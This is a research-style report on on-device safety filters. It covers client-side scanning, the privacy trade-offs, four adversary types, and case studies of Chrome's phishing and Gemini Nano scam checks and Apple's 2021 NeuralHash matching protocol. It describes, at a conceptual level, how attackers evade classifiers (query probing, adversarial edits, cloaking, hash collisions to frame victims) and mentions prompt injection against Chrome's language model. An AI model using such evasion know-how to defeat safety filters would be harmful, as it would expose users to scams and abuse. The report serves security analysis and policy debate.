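# On-device safety filters: user privacy and attackers' access to the model

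## What an on-device safety filter is and what changes when it leaves the server

A safety filter is software that assesses content (a photograph, a web page, a message, a request to a chatbot) and warns the user, blocks the content or reports it. An on-device filter does this on the user's own phone or computer. Browsers use such filters to detect phishing pages, which imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords. Phones use them to detect nude pictures. Some governments want them to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in end-to-end encrypted messages, which the messaging company cannot check itself because only the sender and the recipient can decrypt them. Checking content on the device for material that someone else has specified is called client-side scanning.

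Most technology companies have filtered content on their own servers. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), a critique of client-side scanning by fourteen security researchers, gives two reasons. Customers opening an account accept rules about what they may upload. Their data is also already on machines powerful enough to search it. A filter on the device can do the same job without sending the content anywhere, but everyone who owns the device then has a working copy of the filter, including people who want to defeat it.

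### The five components

A filter has up to five components: a model, a threshold, a reference list, a verdict and a report.

The model turns content into something a computer can compare. One common type is a learned classifier, which uses its weights, the numbers set during training, to give each item a score, such as how likely a picture is to show nudity. Another type is a perceptual hash function, which reduces an image to a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses it. The threshold is the score, or the number of matches, above which the filter acts. The reference list holds the fingerprints or web addresses of items already known to be bad; a pure classifier doesn't need one. The verdict is the outcome for a given item. The report, if there is one, is the information the filter then sends to anyone other than the user.

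A perceptual hash can find only close copies of images on its list, whereas a classifier can flag new images. Both make mistakes, including false positives, where the filter flags permitted content. One source of false positives in perceptual hashing is a collision, where two different images have the same fingerprint. Abelson and colleagues regard accidental collisions as unavoidable, because a function that gives similar images similar fingerprints cannot also give every image a unique one.

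False-positive rates vary widely by method. In *SoK*, a 2023 survey of 119 papers on moderating encrypted services, Scheffler and Mayer put the rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for typical learned classifiers, and between 1 in 1,000 and about 1 in 100 million for perceptual hashes. Exact matching has practically no false positives, but changing a few pixels defeats it. They calculated that a perceptual hash matching the best published claim, 3 errors in 100 million, would wrongly flag about 135 pictures a day on WhatsApp, assuming 4.5 billion harmless images daily. At 1 in 1,000, it would wrongly flag 4.5 million a day.

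Each component can sit on the device or on a server, and deployed and proposed systems divide them differently. In conventional server scanning, the company holds all five. A curator such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of abuse images, supplies a list of fingerprints. The company's server fingerprints each upload and compares it with the list, human reviewers may look at the matches, and the company reports those they confirm. In the client-side version that Abelson and colleagues describe, the list reaches the phone in an ordinary software update and the phone does the first comparison. A match then probably goes to the server for a second automated scan, and perhaps to a human reviewer. This version moves the model, the list and the first verdict to the phone but leaves the final verdict and the report with the company.

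The work can be divided between phone and server in other ways. A spam filter can keep everything on the phone and report to nobody. Apple's 2021 plan to match photographs against known abuse images used cryptography to split the comparison between phone and server. In Lawfare's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning*, the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig describes three options for handling a match: the software can simply refuse to send the image, it can also notify the service provider, or it can notify the police directly.

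Moving the model to a phone limits the filter even if no one attacks it. A server can run a model too large for a phone, and it can compare items across millions of accounts. Spam filters depend heavily on data from many accounts because they retrain every day on the messages that users mark as spam, while a phone has only one person's mail.

### What stays private, and from whom

Compared with a server that receives everything, a purely local filter improves privacy because photographs, pages and messages are not sent to a company to be judged. The gain is real only if nothing else that reveals their content is sent either. Scheffler and Mayer do not consider a scheme compatible with end-to-end encryption if it sends the provider a hash of every message, because the provider could hash a political meme and see who had shared it.

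Three groups lose access to the user's content. The company's staff can no longer read it, whether out of curiosity or on instruction. Intruders who break into the company's servers do not find it there. A court or agency cannot order the company to hand over data it never held, though it may still be able to seize the phone.

None of this helps if the company receives the content in readable form for some other reason, such as an unencrypted backup. An on-device filter improves privacy for someone whose webmail provider was already reading their messages, but it intrudes on someone whose messages nobody had scanned before. Abelson and colleagues object that client-side scanning can examine files that would never have left the device, including notes people write for themselves.

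If an on-device filter reports what it flags, the user loses some of the privacy gained by moving the filter off the server. Scheffler and Mayer distinguish two guarantees. Under full client privacy, neither the provider nor any other third party learns anything new, because the verdict stays with the user. Under partial client privacy, that holds for all messages except those the filter flags. This exception covers any flagged message, whether or not it is illegal, so every false positive exposes an innocent message. They write that the moderator in effect holds a special key to the flagged class, and that if somebody makes that class broad enough, the encryption protects nothing.

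In their survey, whether a filter kept its verdict private or reported it varied with the filter's purpose. Almost all designs against spam and malware, which protect the user, kept the verdict private. Of eight designs for child safety, two kept it private, two reported matches to others, and four left the question open. A small change to the software on the device is enough to make a filter that keeps its verdicts private start reporting them. A report can do harm even if it never reaches a company. Abelson and colleagues point out that a nudity filter that alerts a parent may disclose a gay teenager's private life to the family before the teenager has chosen to.

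### What an attacker can learn

Suppose a filter blocks any picture that scores above 0.80, and a particular picture scores 0.83. How much a person can learn about that decision depends on their kind of access. With query access, they can submit inputs and see the answers. White-box access means they have the model itself, so they can inspect its inner workings and use them in calculations.

If the person can query the filter but sees only its verdict, they learn that the picture is blocked, but not that it missed passing by 0.03. If a slightly altered copy is blocked too, they cannot tell whether the alteration made any difference. If the filter also displays its score, they can see that a copy scoring 0.81 is closer to passing than the original, and they can estimate the threshold from a handful of scores and verdicts. With the weights, they can privately compute the score of any picture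 and see how each part of the picture contributes to it. That makes it easier to find adversarial inputs, which are content altered on purpose so that a model misjudges it, because calculation replaces much of the trial and error.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "white-box" in a stricter sense that includes knowledge of the training data. The owner of a phone with a filter on it usually has the weights but not the training data, which NIST would call "gray-box" access. The owner may still be able to recover some of that data, since researchers have repeatedly recovered training examples from finished models. Abelson and colleagues conclude that large parts of any model trained on abuse images would have to remain in the cloud.

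Keeping a model's weights secret does not by itself stop an attacker. NIST's review of the research found that models are vulnerable even when they return only a verdict, and that recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. But a server can also count a person's queries, slow them down, and ban an account whose queries look like probing. Abelson and colleagues call this query control and consider it the only real defence known against the extraction of a model or its training data. It is not possible with a copied model, because whoever holds the copy can query it as often as they like without being observed.

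Even if a model's weights are well hidden inside a phone, an attacker can use its offline verdicts to learn how the filter will judge an input. A model that can be consulted this way is called an oracle. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on telling real media from synthetic, raises this concern about detectors for invisible watermarks. It advises against opening them to the public without additional safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys.

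A good deal of evasion needs no access to the model's weights. NIST cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues on a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made simple edits to the images, without calculating anything. White-box access still lets skilled attackers do more, and they can share their results.

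### Four adversaries

The device's owner is sometimes the attacker and sometimes the person the filter protects, so who the attacker is matters as much as what they have access to.

The first adversary is an owner who wants to evade a filter on their own device. This person has the model and unlimited time, and can also take simple steps such as switching the filter off or moving to an app without one. Two people who cooperate can encrypt their files before the filter checks them. Scheffler and Mayer hold that no filter can stop a sufficiently determined pair from doing this. They guess that most offenders would not take the trouble, but say they know of no research on the question.

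In other cases, the attacker is a sender trying to get a phishing page, a scam or an unwanted nude picture past a recipient's filter. The recipient owns the device and wants the filter to work. The sender has no access to the recipient's phone, but if every phone carries the same model, the sender can test content on their own phone and send only what passes.

An attacker can also try to get an innocent person flagged by finding a harmless-looking image that collides with an entry on the reference list and sending it to the victim. Abelson and colleagues note that people already harass journalists by sending them real abuse images and then reporting the journalists to the authorities, and that automatic reporting could make this possible on a larger scale. They add that WhatsApp, as of 2023, saved received pictures to the phone's photo library by default, so the victim would not have to do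 anything. Attackers can also overwhelm reviewers with false alarms by sending many colliding images. These attacks depend on the filter reporting matches to someone else, because a filter that only warns the device's owner would respond to a planted picture with just a puzzling warning.

The last adversary is the filter's operator, or a government with power over the operator, that wants the filter to look for more. It can add entries to the list, lower the threshold or change who receives the reports without having to break anything, and the next update carries the change to every device. One precedent is China's Green Dam, which Abelson and colleagues describe as the first client-side scanning system deployed at scale. From 2009 the government required it on all personal computers sold in the country. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such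 as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. It was also so badly written that any website a user visited could take control of the computer.

Keeping the model and the list secret hinders the evader, the sender and anyone who wants to frame someone. It also makes it easier for an operator to widen the search, because outsiders cannot see what the filter searches for.

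### The argument over secrecy

The case for openness dates back to at least 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "the enemy knows the system". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces how this principle became orthodoxy in computer security. It also concedes a point that defenders of openness often skip, which is that hiding a design helps somewhat because an attacker first has to work out how it functions. But it argues that relying on secrecy creates false confidence and keeps away the outside researchers who would have found the flaws.

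The writer Cory Doctorow applied the principle to content moderation ("como") in Pluralistic's *como is infosec* (2022). He argued that technology companies that would never trust a secret encryption algorithm defend secrecy as the only way to keep their moderation working. Muffett, a former engineer on Facebook's Site Integrity team, replied in *Abuse Prevention is Tradecraft*. He wrote that detecting abuse means adding up many weak signals, like a poker player's tells, which become less useful once the other players know you have noticed them. He called this information asymmetry and compared it to a password, which one side knows and the other does not.

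Muffett's argument depends on this comparison. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two conditions under which a defence may keep a secret: the defender can easily replace it after a leak, and nobody can extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both. Muffett's signals nearly meet the first while they stay on a server, where he says staff adjust the methods from week to week. His argument is much weaker once the signals ship to every phone, because they then change only as fast as phones install updates.

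A classifier's weights are hard to keep secret and hard to replace. The device's owner already has them, and each answer the model gives reveals something about them. Replacing them means training a new model, which may well share the old one's weaknesses, since NIST reports that adversarial inputs made for one model often work on another. For a similar reason, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) rates the security gained from a secret design as quite limited. A threshold is easy to change, but the example of 0.83 and 0.80 shows that an attacker can find it with few queries.

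Researchers have tried to give classifiers a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier with a public design and a secret component. It assumes that the attacker cannot reach the secret component and does not address white-box attacks, so it does not protect against someone who owns the phone. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds different keys into copies of a network so that an input made to fool one copy fails against the others. That would hinder a sender who tests inputs on their own phone first, but not an owner attacking the copy on their own phone. Its designers thought it impractical to give an individual key to each unit of a mass-market product that sells for a few dollars. Abelson and colleagues similarly recommend varying the algorithms between users where possible, so that one failure does not expose everybody.

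Cryptography also has proofs behind it. According to NIST, the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and most defences are used because they appear to work. Hall and colleagues, though sympathetic to openness, argue that once people know how a system judges them, they adjust their behaviour to suit it, so publishing the full details can make the system less effective. They know of no good analogue to this problem in security.

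The strongest reply concerns accountability rather than robustness. If a filter looks for CSAM, nobody can legally publish the images it was trained on, and nobody can safely publish the model either, because a model can leak its training data. Outsiders then have no reliable way to check what the filter searches for. Abelson and colleagues conclude that such a system cannot be both secret and accountable. This matters less for a filter that only warns the device's owner about phishing, since an operator would gain little by widening what it searches for. When a filter reports to the police, outsiders' inability to check it seems to me too serious a problem to leave to trust in the operator.

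Developers still try to hide models on phones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, describes tools that rename a model's parts, wrap its parameters and insert extra layers to confuse anyone inspecting it. It lists the robustness of these disguises as an open problem. Enclaves, which are hardware-isolated parts of a computer, and cryptographic matching are meant to give stronger protection. Developers can also assume the attacker has the model and train it on adversarial inputs in advance. NIST counts this among the more resilient defences, though it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary content. Research on defending models on the phone itself lags behind. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial attacks make up about a third of the attack literature it reviewed, and that none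 of the defence papers addressed them.

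## Chrome's phishing filter, from a model in the browser to a shared decision

Google Chrome has run a phishing classifier on users' computers since at least 2012. This is a comparatively easy case for an on-device filter because the device's owner wants it to work. The attacker is an outsider with a fake login page, but can still install Chrome and test the page on the same model that every potential victim runs.

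### Why the classifier is in the browser

Chrome's first defence against phishing is a list of known dangerous sites' addresses, which a Google service called Safe Browsing collects. Chrome warns anyone who tries to open one of these sites. The list can only include sites that Google has already found, and by then the attack may be over. According to the Chromium Blog's *All About Safe Browsing* (2012), phishing attacks often last only a few hours. Google therefore added a classifier that examines each page when the user visits it, including pages nobody has reported.

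Chrome used a local classifier to check pages and sent an address to Google for further analysis only when the page looked suspicious enough. If every browser had sent in every address, Google would have had a record of everything its users read. Google promised to use the reports only against malicious activity, and to delete details such as the user's IP address after two weeks, keeping only the address of the page.

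The browser can also see pages that Google's crawlers miss. Some phishing sites use cloaking, showing a harmless page to visitors that look like security crawlers and the fake login page to everyone else. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) lists cloaking among the reasons for checking pages in the browser, along with spear phishing, which targets so few people that the page may never reach a blocklist. The paper cites earlier research in which 75% of victims reached a phishing page before the blocklist covered it.

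### What Chrome examined and what it reported

Pourmohamad and colleagues spent three years reverse-engineering Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, in versions from 2019 to 2023. They found two classifiers. One scores a page's content, using its address, structure and the terms in its text. The newer one scores the page's appearance by comparing its visual elements with a list of targets, each with its own threshold. A single score above its threshold is enough to flag the page.

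As part of its visual check, Chrome counts how often each colour appears on a page and compares that profile with stored ones. According to the Chromium Blog's *Faster and more efficient phishing detection in M92* (2021), Chrome sent no images out of the browser by default, so the user's machine had to do all the counting, on screens that could have more than 14 million pixels. A rewrite that year cut the average wait for a result from 1.8 seconds to 100 milliseconds, which matters because a warning is little use once the user has typed the password.

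A classifier in a browser has to be fast, simple and able to work from information already on the device. Pourmohamad and colleagues reviewed 25 academic papers on phishing against these three conditions and a fourth, that a defence should work against more than one kind of attack. They found that most of the proposed defences would not suit a browser.

Chrome downloads both models and their thresholds from Google. Until September 2020, the content classifier had a fixed threshold of 0.5. After that, Google set the threshold from its servers, and the researchers saw it at about 0.9, then 0.2, then 0.5 again. Google could now retune the filter without releasing a new version of the browser, but anyone with a copy of Chrome also received the new threshold.

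When a page scored above a threshold, Chrome sent Google the page's address and a set of 21 features. Accounts differ on what happened next. In Google's 2012 description, the company analysed the page before Chrome showed any warning. Pourmohamad and colleagues write that Chrome warned the user based on its own score and reported the page at the same time. In both accounts, Google's servers also assessed the page, but the researchers could not observe how. If the servers confirmed the page as phishing, its address went onto the Safe Browsing blocklist. Firefox, Safari and Opera also use that list, so a report from one person's browser could lead to warnings in many others.

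When the classifier wrongly flags an innocent page, the report sends Google the page's address, which can contain sensitive information. The researchers also found that Chrome's password protection sends a list of the sites for which the user has stored the same password.

### Attacks on the two classifiers

In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues showed that changing a page could drastically alter the score it received from the original classifier, which over a billion people used at the time. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao and colleagues found that altered phishing pages could completely bypass the image-based successor while still looking convincing. They also found that even lightweight defences made the model significantly more robust.

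The success of lightweight defences suggests that some of the weakness came from the particular model and not from its location.

### How well the filter worked in practice

Tests that Pourmohamad and colleagues ran in May 2020 suggest that phishers did not need anything so sophisticated. The researchers visited 300 verified phishing sites, and Chrome never scored 34% of them. The most common cause, in 37% of those failures, was that the model had not loaded. An attacker can provoke some of the other failures, but this one looks like an ordinary software fault.

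In the paper's main result, Chrome recognised only 14% of the phishing sites it scored. The paper is inconsistent about the date of this figure. Its text gives 14% for May 2020, but its comparison of successive models shows Chrome missing 96% of sites that month and seems to show 14% recognition only for the last model. In either case, the filter missed most phishing. The researchers did not measure false positives, so their results cannot show whether Google had accepted a low detection rate to avoid false alarms.

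They also tested whether detection in one browser led to protection for others. For this they built harmless imitations of phishing sites and watched for a week to see which ones Google blocklisted. In May 2020 Google blocklisted just one of the 175 sites that they had not reported to it directly. They told Google about the problem in February 2021, and Google agreed with the findings. By April 2023 the results for unreported sites were much better, but only for the plainest kind of phishing page:

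| Type of page (April 2023) | Standard Protection | Enhanced Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Login page, no cloaking | 34 of 70 blocklisted | 23 of 35 |
| Login page, with cloaking | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| No login form at first | 0 of 35 | 0 of 35 |

Standard Protection is Chrome's default, and Enhanced Protection is an optional mode that sends Google more data. With groups this small, the difference between the modes could be chance, but the difference between the rows could not. That second difference matters to the argument about secrecy because attackers can cloak a page or leave out the login form without knowing the model's weights, so hiding the model would not have helped Chrome catch these pages.

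Google was also slow, blocklisting none of the sites in the first half hour and only 10% in the first hour. These figures measure how well the blocklist protected later visitors, but someone whose own browser flagged the page could have seen a warning sooner.

### The 2025 design: the device describes, the server decides

In May 2025 Google announced a new check for users of Enhanced Protection. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe how it uses Gemini Nano, a version of Google's language model that runs on the device. A tech support scam tries to convince people that their computer has a virus, so that they pay for a useless repair or let the scammer take control remotely. Suppose a page fills the screen with a virus alert under the name of a well-known software company. The check then has five steps:

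1. The page does something typical of these scams, such as locking the keyboard. This triggers the check. Chrome runs the model sparingly because it is demanding on the computer.
2. Chrome gives Gemini Nano the contents of the page and asks for certain signals, including the brand that appears on it and its apparent purpose.
3. Chrome sends those signals to Safe Browsing.
4. Safe Browsing combines them with other information that Google has about the site, and decides whether it is probably a scam.
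5. If it is, Chrome covers the page with a warning.

Google soon used its servers in the first step as well, to help choose which pages Chrome summarised. According to Google's *Chrome 137 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025), Chrome at first summarised only pages that locked the keyboard. From version 137 it also summarised pages selected using a reputation score calculated on Google's servers. Chrome could therefore check a scam page even if it didn't lock the keyboard.

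The case for keeping the model on the device was much the same as in 2012, but there was less time to detect a malicious site. Bawa and colleagues write that the average malicious site now exists for less than ten minutes, so it can be gone before a crawler finds it. A model in the browser can also check the page exactly as the victim sees it.

This design leaves attackers with half of the filter, the local model. They can see how it describes any page they write, and no server counts their queries. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by the security company TrendAI, reports that Chrome installs a 4.27-gigabyte AI model on qualifying desktops without asking, and that any secure website the user visits can run it with no rate limit.

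The server does not reveal the site's reputation, the other information it holds about the site or the rule it uses to reach a verdict. An attacker can still open their own page in Chrome and see if a warning appears. But with Enhanced Protection on, each test sends Google information about the page, which may end up on the blocklist before the first victim arrives. Google thus regains some of the control over queries that it would lose with a purely local filter.

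Using a language model also introduced a new weakness, prompt injection, in which someone places text in a page to change the model's answer. Bawa and colleagues described this as a potential exploit that Google was still working to address.

The check sent a short description of the page from the user's device, in addition to what Enhanced Protection already sent. Few pages triggered the check, so few descriptions left the device. Google divided the work similarly on phones. According to Google's *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), Chrome on Android looks for scams in a page's visual features and then gets the final verdict from Safe Browsing, again only with Enhanced Protection.

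### What Standard and Enhanced Protection send

Even Standard Protection now sends more than the 2012 design did. Chrome keeps a list of safe sites on the device and normally sends Google a disguised part of the address of any site not on the list. The request goes through another company's server, which hides the user's IP address, so neither company can connect the site's real address to the user. The table follows Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* but leaves out the 2025 additions.

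| | Standard Protection | Enhanced Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Site that Chrome does not recognise | Disguised part of the address, through a privacy server | Address and bits of page content, to Google |
| Page or action that looks suspicious | Visual features; sometimes the full address and bits of page content, directly to Google | The same |
| Other data | Checks on downloads and extensions against lists of unsafe ones | Information on downloads, extension activity and the computer's system |
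| Link to the user's Google account | None described | Yes, if signed in |

The two modes differ mainly in what they send during ordinary browsing. A Standard user sends readable page content only when something looks wrong, whereas an Enhanced user may send it just because Google has no information about the site. An Enhanced user who reads obscure websites therefore gives up more privacy than one who keeps to popular ones.

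### The system in late 2026

On 20 October 2026 Google announced that it had moved the Gemini scam check from the device to its own servers. *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some page text can now go to Google for checking. Chrome also examines commands that users copy from web pages, to stop ClickFix, a trick in which a site persuades people to run a harmful command on their own computer. *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Chrome can send the contents of the clipboard to Google for this check.

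The changes apply to Enhanced Protection, which more than a billion people had switched on at Google's last count, in 2025. Google can still see the page as the user's browser receives it, which was one of the main benefits it claimed for the on-device design. Users lose the local step that reduced a page to a short description. Scammers can no longer inspect the model that reads the page or see its description, so they have only the warnings to work from.

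Chrome now shows a milder warning for "suspicious" sites, about which Google is less confident, and keeps the full red page for "dangerous" ones. An attacker who tests a page can therefore get three results instead of two (no warning, the milder warning or the red page), in effect a very coarse score. Google has not published the thresholds between these results or the patterns that trigger the milder warning. Rijo points out that Google has also not explained how the owner of a legitimate site would find out about a mistaken warning or get it reviewed.

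Google's claims for Enhanced Protection have grown quickly. In May 2025, Bawa and Parakh (2025) wrote in *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* that it kept users twice as safe as Standard Protection. By October 2026, the figure had risen to ten times. Hesse (2026) notes in *Google Chrome verbessert Schutz vor Phishing und Online-Betrug* that the newer figure compares the average number of warnings shown, not the number of attacks stopped. A false alarm therefore raises the figure as much as a warning about a real scam, and Google introduced the milder warning partly so that Chrome could show more warnings.

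## Apple's 2021 plan to match photos against known abuse images

In August 2021 Apple announced a filter meant to detect offenses by the phone's owner, whereas Chrome's phishing filter protects the computer's owner. As a phone uploaded photos to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, the filter would compare them with a list of known CSAM, and Apple would report anyone who had stored enough matching images. Apple never switched the filter on, but it published the protocol, the security proofs and a review of the threats it considered, so readers can work out what the phone's owner and Apple would each have learned.

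Apple could have searched the photos on its own servers. The security engineer Eric Rescorla noted in Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* that photos in iCloud were not end-to-end encrypted and that Apple probably held the keys. He found the choice to scan on the device puzzling, and guessed that Apple wanted to introduce end-to-end encryption and needed a way to deal with CSAM first. Apple argued in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) that its system was more private than scanning in the cloud because the company would find out only about people with a collection of known abuse images. As long as Apple kept the keys, though, users also had to trust it not to look at their other photos.

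### What Apple and the user had to keep from each other

The plan was meant to keep innocent photos hidden from Apple and the list used for matching hidden from the phone's owner. Rescorla noted that hiding the list would hinder both evasion and attempts to frame people.

Private set intersection is a cryptographic protocol that finds the entries two lists share without revealing the rest. In many versions, both parties can see which entries matched. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which only Apple gets a result, and gets the details only once the number of matches passes a threshold. The phone sends one message per photo and receives no reply.

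### The fingerprint and the blinded list

The phone first reduced each photo to a fingerprint, apparently 96 bits long, with a perceptual hash function called NeuralHash. A neural network turned the picture into a set of numbers. The software then took a series of measurements of those numbers and kept one bit from each (The Eclectic Light Company, *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM*, 2021). Apple (2021) stressed in its threat review that it had not trained NeuralHash on abuse images.

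PhotoDNA, an older perceptual hash, gives altered copies of a picture similar fingerprints. Caudill (2021) pointed out that NeuralHash was supposed to give them identical ones. The cryptography required this because it could test only whether two fingerprints were equal, not whether they were close. But the same picture could produce slightly different fingerprints on different Apple devices, because rounding errors built up across the more than 200 layers of NeuralHash's neural network. Rescorla considered this a minor problem that Apple could solve by making the devices agree or by adding the variant fingerprints to the list.

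Apple did not have the abuse images, so it planned to collect fingerprints of them from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and other child-safety organisations. It would keep only the fingerprints that at least two organisations under different governments had supplied. It then had to put this list on every phone in a form that nobody could read.

Apple would choose a secret number, α, and convert each fingerprint x into a point H(x) on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but infeasible to work out the number from the result. It would multiply each point by α and store the result, αH(x), in a table, at one of two positions determined by the fingerprint. It would fill the empty positions with random points so that nobody could tell which positions were in use. Apple accepted that it would have to drop a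 few fingerprints that did not fit in the table.

Apple would send the finished table to every device in the world in the same operating-system update, along with one more point, L = αG, where G is a public standard point. Without α, a phone's owner could learn the list's length but not its contents.

### The voucher attached to each photo

The phone would send an encrypted package, called a safety voucher, with every photo it uploaded. The voucher held the photo's fingerprint and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. Apple could open the voucher's outer layer only if the photo's fingerprint was on the list.

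Suppose the photo's fingerprint is y. The phone looks up the point P at the matching position in the table, picks two random numbers, β and γ, and calculates two new points:

Q = βH(y) + γG

S = βP + γL

It turns S into a key, locks the voucher with it, and sends Apple the voucher and Q, but not S. Apple multiplies Q by its secret number and gets αQ = βαH(y) + γL. If y is on the list, then P is αH(y), so αQ equals S and Apple has the key. If y is not on the list, P is some other point, αQ has no useful relation to S, and the voucher stays shut. (The phone actually does this twice, once for each position where the fingerprint could be.)

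The phone performs the same calculation whether P is αH(y) or an unrelated point, and it can't distinguish the two without α. It therefore can't determine whether a photo matches, even though it does the first part of the matching.

### Secret sharing and synthetic vouchers

After opening the outer layer, Apple still could not see the small copy of the photo, because it was inside a second layer that the phone had encrypted with a single key for the whole account. One share of that key was stored next to the second layer.

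The shares came from a method called threshold secret sharing. Two points are enough to fix a straight line, but many lines pass through a single point. More complicated curves need more points. The phone would hide the account key in a curve that took about 30 points to fix, and put one point in each voucher. Once Apple had opened enough vouchers, it could reconstruct the curve, recover the key and unlock the second layer of every match. With one point too few, every possible key would remain equally likely. Pinkas (2021), in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, noted that the secret sharing would withstand even an attacker with unlimited computing power.

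Apple could still have learned how many matches an account had by counting the vouchers that opened, even if there were only four. To prevent this, the phone would replace some of its real vouchers with synthetic ones, whose outer layer always opened but whose share was random. In an example from Decentralized Thoughts, a blog on cryptography and distributed systems, 95 of an account's vouchers open, of which 25 are real matches and 70 are synthetic. Apple could not tell the two kinds apart or recover the key until the real matches passed the threshold. An algorithm could then pick out the shares that fitted a common pattern and discard the random ones.

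Synthetic vouchers only partly hid the number of matches in an account. As Rescorla observed, an account could not have more matches than vouchers that opened. Someone who knew how often phones produced synthetic vouchers could also estimate the number of real matches, and could estimate fairly precisely how common CSAM was across all accounts.

### Checks on Apple's servers

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple would run a second perceptual hash on the small copies, to catch harmless pictures that someone had altered to match NeuralHash fingerprints. Apple kept the details of this hash secret and would run it only on its servers. If the second hash confirmed the matches, Apple employees would look at the copies. Apple did not have the original abuse images to compare them with, so the employees would judge only whether the pictures showed child abuse. If they did, Apple would disable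 the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police, and the user could appeal.

| Step | What the phone could reveal to its owner | What Apple would know |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The photo's fingerprint | Nothing yet |
| Blinded list | The length of the list | The listed fingerprints, but not the images |
| Voucher | Nothing about whether the photo matched | Whether the outer layer opens; if not, the photo is not a match |
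| Below the threshold | Which vouchers are synthetic | Which photos might be matches, but not which really are |
| Above the threshold | Nothing new | The number of matches, with a fingerprint and small copy of each |
| Second fingerprint | Nothing | Whether the small copies also match |
| Human review | Nothing, unless Apple disables the account | Whether the pictures show abuse |

Apple designed the system so that the phone could not determine which photos matched. If it could, an offender could test one picture after another to find out what was on the list. *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (Forsyth, 2021), a favourable review by a computer-vision researcher, concluded that offenders would have no way to find abuse images that were safe to upload. That is true of the matching, but NeuralHash was also on the phone, and anyone who extracted it could check, without seeing the list, whether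 altering a picture changed its fingerprint.

The system examined only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, so an offender could evade it without any expertise by turning iCloud Photos off.

### Why Apple chose 30 matches

Apple compared 100 million photos that were not CSAM with the fingerprints from NCMEC's collection and got 3 false positives. In a separate test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults, it got none. To be safe, it then assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photo in a million. That is about 33 times the error rate in the first test, though Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude.

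Even at such low rates, reporting accounts for a single match would have harmed many people. If one photo in a million matched falsely, an account with 20,000 photos would average 0.02 false matches, so about one such account in 50 would have at least one. Requiring several matches makes a false report far less likely because several separate errors would have to occur in the same account. For an account of this size, requiring six matches would be enough to bring the chance of a false report below one in a trillion.

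Apple set a target of a one in a trillion chance of wrongly flagging any given account. Its technical summary gives this as a yearly rate, while the threat review mentions no period. To meet the target, Apple assumed a photo library larger than any customer's and arrived at a threshold of 30 matches. It did not publish the size of this library, but it can be inferred from the other figures.

The following calculation is this report's, not Apple's. If false matches are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A library of N photos has an average of λ = N/1,000,000 false matches, and the chance of at least 30 is the sum of e^(−λ)λ^k/k! for k ≥ 30. That chance reaches one in a trillion when λ is about 5.8, or about 5.8 million photos. At the error rate Apple measured, the chance for the same library would be about 1 in 10^55. It is not entirely clear from Apple's documents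 whether the 30th or 31st match would unlock the vouchers. If it was the 31st, the library needed to reach one in a trillion would be about 6.2 million photos.

These margins are very wide, but they depend on the matches being independent. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (Tsai, 2021) quotes the researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis, who pointed out that people take bursts of nearly identical photos. If one photo in a burst matched by chance, the others might match too. The protocol would not count the same upload twice, but it would count two different photos with the same fingerprint as two matches. A burst of 30 could therefore get an account flagged because of one accidental match, unless Apple had guarded against this in some other way.

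The test on pornography was also too small to confirm Apple's assumed error rate for such pictures. Finding no errors in 500,000 of them is consistent with a true rate as high as about six in a million. This matters less than the bursts do, because even at that rate an ordinary library would almost never reach 30 independent matches.

Apple published no comparable figure for the images its system would miss. Caudill objected to this, and to the lack of any adversarial testing in Apple's documents. Forsyth, who had seen more of Apple's data, said only that the miss rate was "moderate". With a threshold of 30 matches, a system with a moderate miss rate would still catch large collections. If NeuralHash missed half the listed images, someone with 100 of them would have about 50 matches, but someone with 20 would stay below the threshold even if it missed none.

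This arithmetic doesn't apply to deliberate collisions. If somebody makes 30 harmless pictures designed to match entries on the list, and all 30 end up in a victim's library, they will all match every time. In Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, Rescorla called Apple's procedure fairly reasonable for accidental matches but useless against an attacker.

In his review, Pinkas called the chance of a false match negligible, comparable to guessing an encryption key. He meant the chance that the protocol would treat a fingerprint as listed when it was not. His estimate excludes innocent photos that have the same fingerprint as an abuse image, because the protocol is working correctly when it reports those as matches.

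### The recovery of NeuralHash in August 2021

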